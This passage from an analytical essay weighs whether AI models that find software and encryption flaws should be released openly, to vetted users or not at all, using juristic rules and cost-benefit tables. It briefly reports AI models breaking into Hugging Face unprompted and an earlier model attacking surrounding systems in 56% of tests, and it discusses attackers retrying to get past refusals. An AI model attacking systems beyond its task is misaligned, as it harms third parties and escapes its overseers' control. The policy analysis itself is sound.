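The last part forces the company to decide, before it knows the result, how much evidence is enough. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues would narrowly have failed this test, because with about 76 people in each group, its results were compatible with an increase of about six points. With 400 in each group and a success rate near 6% in both, the margin of error would be about 3.3 points, so the trial could rule out a five-point increase. Five points may still be too many if enough people want to start an epidemic, and the company should justify the figure when it publishes the order.

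The order should also specify what happens if nobody has done the review by the review date. A restriction that the company can quickly restore, such as a filter on its own servers, should lapse, because otherwise neglect would keep it in force, as it did in Saudi Arabia. If lifting the restriction would be irreversible, as with publishing the weights, it should stay in force until somebody has examined the evidence.

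## A worked decision: AI that finds weaknesses in software and encryption

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide who should get AI models that are very good at finding flaws in software, and what to do when the models found weaknesses in encryption. We know enough about these decisions to work through every step for this capability, from describing it to setting a review date, although some of the numbers are still guesses.

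### Two discoveries in encryption

HAWK was a method of signing digital messages so that recipients could check who sent them. Its designers had entered it in the US standards institute NIST's competition for methods that will withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The model worked with one researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. Experts had thought breaking the smallest version would take about 2^64 steps. The new attack needs about 2^38, or 67 million times fewer. The larger versions are still impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers had intended.

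Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so publishing the attack didn't put anyone at risk. Anthropic ended its account by asking what researchers should do if a model found a weakness in encryption that people rely on.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's new post-quantum standards. Both now plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027,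 several years earlier than they had intended.

*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms in current use. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The agency kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the most important systems. The NSA and two other US agencies denied only an "immediate and widespread threat", which does not rule out a narrow one, and the NSA told the operators of classified networks to speed up at once. Both responses may be right, since a foreign intelligence service has the resources for attacks that ordinary criminals can't carry out.

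### Who got the models

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company did not release the model to the public because nobody yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations, which first had to meet its security requirements.

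On 9 June, Anthropic released two newer models. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but it passed certain risky requests to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic an official notice. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the notice required a licence before any foreigner, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use the Mythos and Fable models. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the company then cut off access to the models for all its customers, including Americans, presumably because it couldn't quickly tell which of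 them were foreign. The cutoff lasted 18 days, until the government withdrew the requirement on 30 June.

OpenAI delayed its model Astra for some weeks because of its skill at hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September, with safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests written to get round its refusals, compared with 59% for an earlier model.

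Vetted users can get more help. OpenAI currently lets individuals apply for a tier called Daybreak Blue, which requires them to prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key. They then get fewer refusals from some models, but not from Astra. Only approved organizations can join Daybreak Red, which reduces Astra's refusals and offers models specialized in security work. Both tiers forbid resale and testing systems without permission. As with an export licence, approval depends on the customer and the intended use.

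### Repairs and attacks

By late May, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an earlier Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious.

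Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had repaired 75 of them. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complains that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic won't release the details. He also denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. He is right about the repairs, but Anthropic counted them early in the 90 days that maintainers usually get to fix a flaw, and probably missed some repairs. The Firefox figures suggest that Mythos was a real improvement on Anthropic's earlier model, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. The figures don't show how Mythos compares with rival models.

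There is less evidence about attackers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organizations and had broken into a few. A well-known break-in in July 2026 involved no malicious user. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, more than 100 companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Their warning is a forecast and doesn't measure what share of users are attackers.

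### The description and the inputs

Suppose a company must decide whether to open such a model to anyone with an account, without safeguards. The act is a search in which a user has the model find a serious flaw in a program and a way to exploit it. The harm is a break-in to somebody's system without permission. The user must first choose a target and decide to exploit the flaw instead of reporting it. Even then, the break-in may fail because the software's maintainer has repaired the flaw and the system's owner has installed the repair.

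| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found by defenders that someone repairs | 14% | Measured: 75 of 530, in May 2026 |
| Attackers' requests that the safeguards stop | 91.5% | Measured by OpenAI in its own tests |
| Time left to prepare for AI-enabled attacks | Months | Estimated by more than 100 companies |
| Searches made by attackers | 2% | Assumed |
| Attackers' searches that cause an extra break-in | 25% | Assumed |
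| Damage from a break-in | $1 million | Assumed |
| Value of a repair | $10,000 | Assumed |
| Defenders' benefit lost because of safeguards | 20% | Assumed |

Of every 1,000 searches, attackers make 20, which cause five extra break-ins (ones that would not have happened without the model) and $5 million of damage. Defenders make the other 980, which lead to about 137 repairs worth $1.37 million. A search therefore has only a 0.5% chance of causing an extra break-in, but a million searches a year would cause 5,000 of them.

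The developer and the typical user mean well, so their intentions don't justify condemning the product. The company still has reason to treat users with different intentions differently if it can tell them apart. But vetting users would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI later tested whether its models would attack surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. An earlier model without its usual safeguards tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. The company therefore has to test and monitor the model as well as vet its customers.

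Restriction also hinders defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates. The assumed loss of 20% may be too low if the refused requests are the most valuable.

### Six verdicts

The table applies six rules to open release without safeguards.

| Rule | Verdict | What would flip it |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Shafi'i's | Permit, because harm is not probable | Knowing that a particular customer is an attacker who will make at least three searches |
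| Malik's, if "numerous" refers to the count | Restrict, because of 5,000 break-ins a year | Far fewer searches: 1,000 a year would cause only five break-ins |
| Ibn Taymiyya's | Forbid, because the damage exceeds the benefit | Repairs of more than 51% of the flaws, or damage below about $274,000 per break-in |
| Weak precaution | Allow release, but require the safeguards | Safeguards that prevent less than 5.5% of the damage |
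| Strong precaution | Forbid until the developer shows that release is safe | Evidence of safety that meets a threshold set in advance |
| Export-control "high probability" | Permit for an ordinary customer | A specific warning sign about the customer, or an official notice |

Raising the share of attackers would not easily change al-Shafi'i's verdict. Even if every user were an attacker, only 25% of searches would lead to a break-in. But an attacker who makes three independent searches has about a 58% chance (1 − 0.75^3) of causing at least one break-in. The company could then refuse that customer under al-Shafi'i's standard and leave the model open to everyone else.

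The verdict under Malik's rule depends on what counts as frequent. A jurist who looked only at the rate might consider harm from one search in 200 to be rare, and so permit the release.

Ibn Taymiyya's rule depends most on the evidence. If maintainers repaired 51% of the flaws that defenders found, the repairs would be worth about as much as the damage. The true break-even repair rate is probably lower, because attackers can't use a flaw once people have installed the repair. If Schneier is right that other models are just as good, attackers gain less from this one. The rule would permit open release if only one in fifteen of the attackers' searches caused an extra break-in.

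The strong version of precaution also counts against withholding the model, since hospitals are in danger if flaws in their software go unrepaired. A 2% chance that a customer is an attacker is far below the high probability that the export standard requires. The US government avoided that requirement in June by sending a notice.

### Open release, vetted access or withholding

The rules that restrict open release mostly don't specify what form the restriction should take. For vetted access, suppose that the approved organizations account for 30% of the repairs and that 1% of the attackers' searches still get through. The amounts below are for 1,000 searches under open release.

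| Option | Value of repairs | Damage from break-ins | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release without safeguards | $1.37 million | $5.00 million | −$3.63 million |
| Open release with safeguards | $1.10 million | $0.43 million | $0.67 million |
| Vetted access only | $0.41 million | $0.05 million | $0.36 million |
| Full withholding | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Open release with safeguards looks best, but the 91.5% figure describes single requests. If every attacker makes two independent attempts, the net result of open release falls to $0.28 million, which is worse than vetted access. With three attempts, open release is slightly worse than withholding the model. OpenAI tries to prevent repeated attempts from succeeding by making Astra refuse more requests from accounts it considers risky.

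Open release with safeguards is better than open release without them, even if defenders repair every flaw. The safeguards would then cost the defenders $1.96 million but prevent $4.58 million of damage. So a company that can add safeguards should do so even when Ibn Taymiyya's rule would permit open release.

On these figures, a company that doesn't yet know how often attackers get past its safeguards should start by giving access only to vetted users. It can add a public version after testing the safeguards against people who keep trying to bypass them. Anthropic did roughly this between April and June. Both companies now offer a public model and give approved users access with fewer restrictions.

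### When others find the same weakness

Full withholding scores zero in the table only because the calculation assumes attackers can't get a similar model elsewhere. In May, Anthropic expected many companies to have one soon. Attackers could then cause the same five break-ins, and defenders would have missed out on the 137 repairs. Withholding a model is useful mainly if somebody repairs the flaws in the meantime.

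An encryption weakness may also not stay secret for long. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that a person reached results similar to Claude's on HAWK later the same week, although that person may have known that an attack existed. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close.

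If others find a weakness at random after an average of *T* months, the chance that somebody has found it within *t* months is 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*). Nobody knows *T* for the weaknesses announced in December. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to have moved their systems within seven months, and the British deadline is 49 months away. If *T* is 12 months, the chance that somebody else finds the weaknesses is 44% by the companies' date and 98% by the British deadline. If *T* is 36 months, the chances are 18% and 74%. Secrecy therefore protects systems fairly well until the companies' date but poorly until the British deadline.

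The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom the companies cite, argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her argument supports looking for weaknesses early, but not necessarily publishing them.

### When a repair reveals the weakness

Attackers can compare a program before and after a repair to see what changed, then attack people who haven't installed the repair. Anthropic therefore usually waits about 45 days after a repair before publishing the details of a flaw. Vetted access helps less here than it seems to, because even a trusted defender must eventually send the repair to everyone.

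With encryption, people have to know which method to stop using. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites use widely. An attacker could treat the list as a clue, but not a very good one, because the NSA had not approved any of these methods for government use. Advice to move everything to the new standards reveals even less, since governments were already giving it because of quantum computers.

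Reassurances can also help attackers. By ruling out the post-quantum standards, Anthropic and OpenAI left attackers fewer places to look. Ducas says the final step of an attack is often easier because researchers know where they want to go, so even news that a weakness exists may help someone find it.

Secrecy also harms defenders. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that NIST has named no algorithms and that outside experts have mostly kept quiet, so the public has to rely on guesses. A hospital that can afford to replace only one system this year doesn't know which to choose. The case for withholding the methods is strong, because an attacker could use them at once and most defenders don't need them. Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to justify, and gets harder as other people come closer to finding the weaknesses themselves.

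The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking encryption, because the world is choosing new methods now. That is a good reason to publish attacks on candidates such as HAWK, but a weaker reason to publish attacks on methods that still protect people's messages.

### Review dates

Because the companies' warning was about a period of months, the company should review the restriction on the software model every three months. It should test whether models that anyone can download find the same flaws. If they do, attackers gain little from the company's model. On the assumed figures, the safeguards cost more than the harm they prevent once fewer than about 1.5% of attackers' searches cause an extra break-in. If nobody carries out the review, the restriction should lapse, since the company can restore it quickly.

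Publishing an attack on encryption can't be undone, so the methods should stay secret until reviewers have examined the evidence. A sensible first review date is 30 June 2027, the date by which Anthropic and OpenAI plan to have moved their own systems. The reviewers should ask how many hospitals, banks and governments have moved theirs, and whether naming the algorithms would help those that haven't more than it would help attackers.
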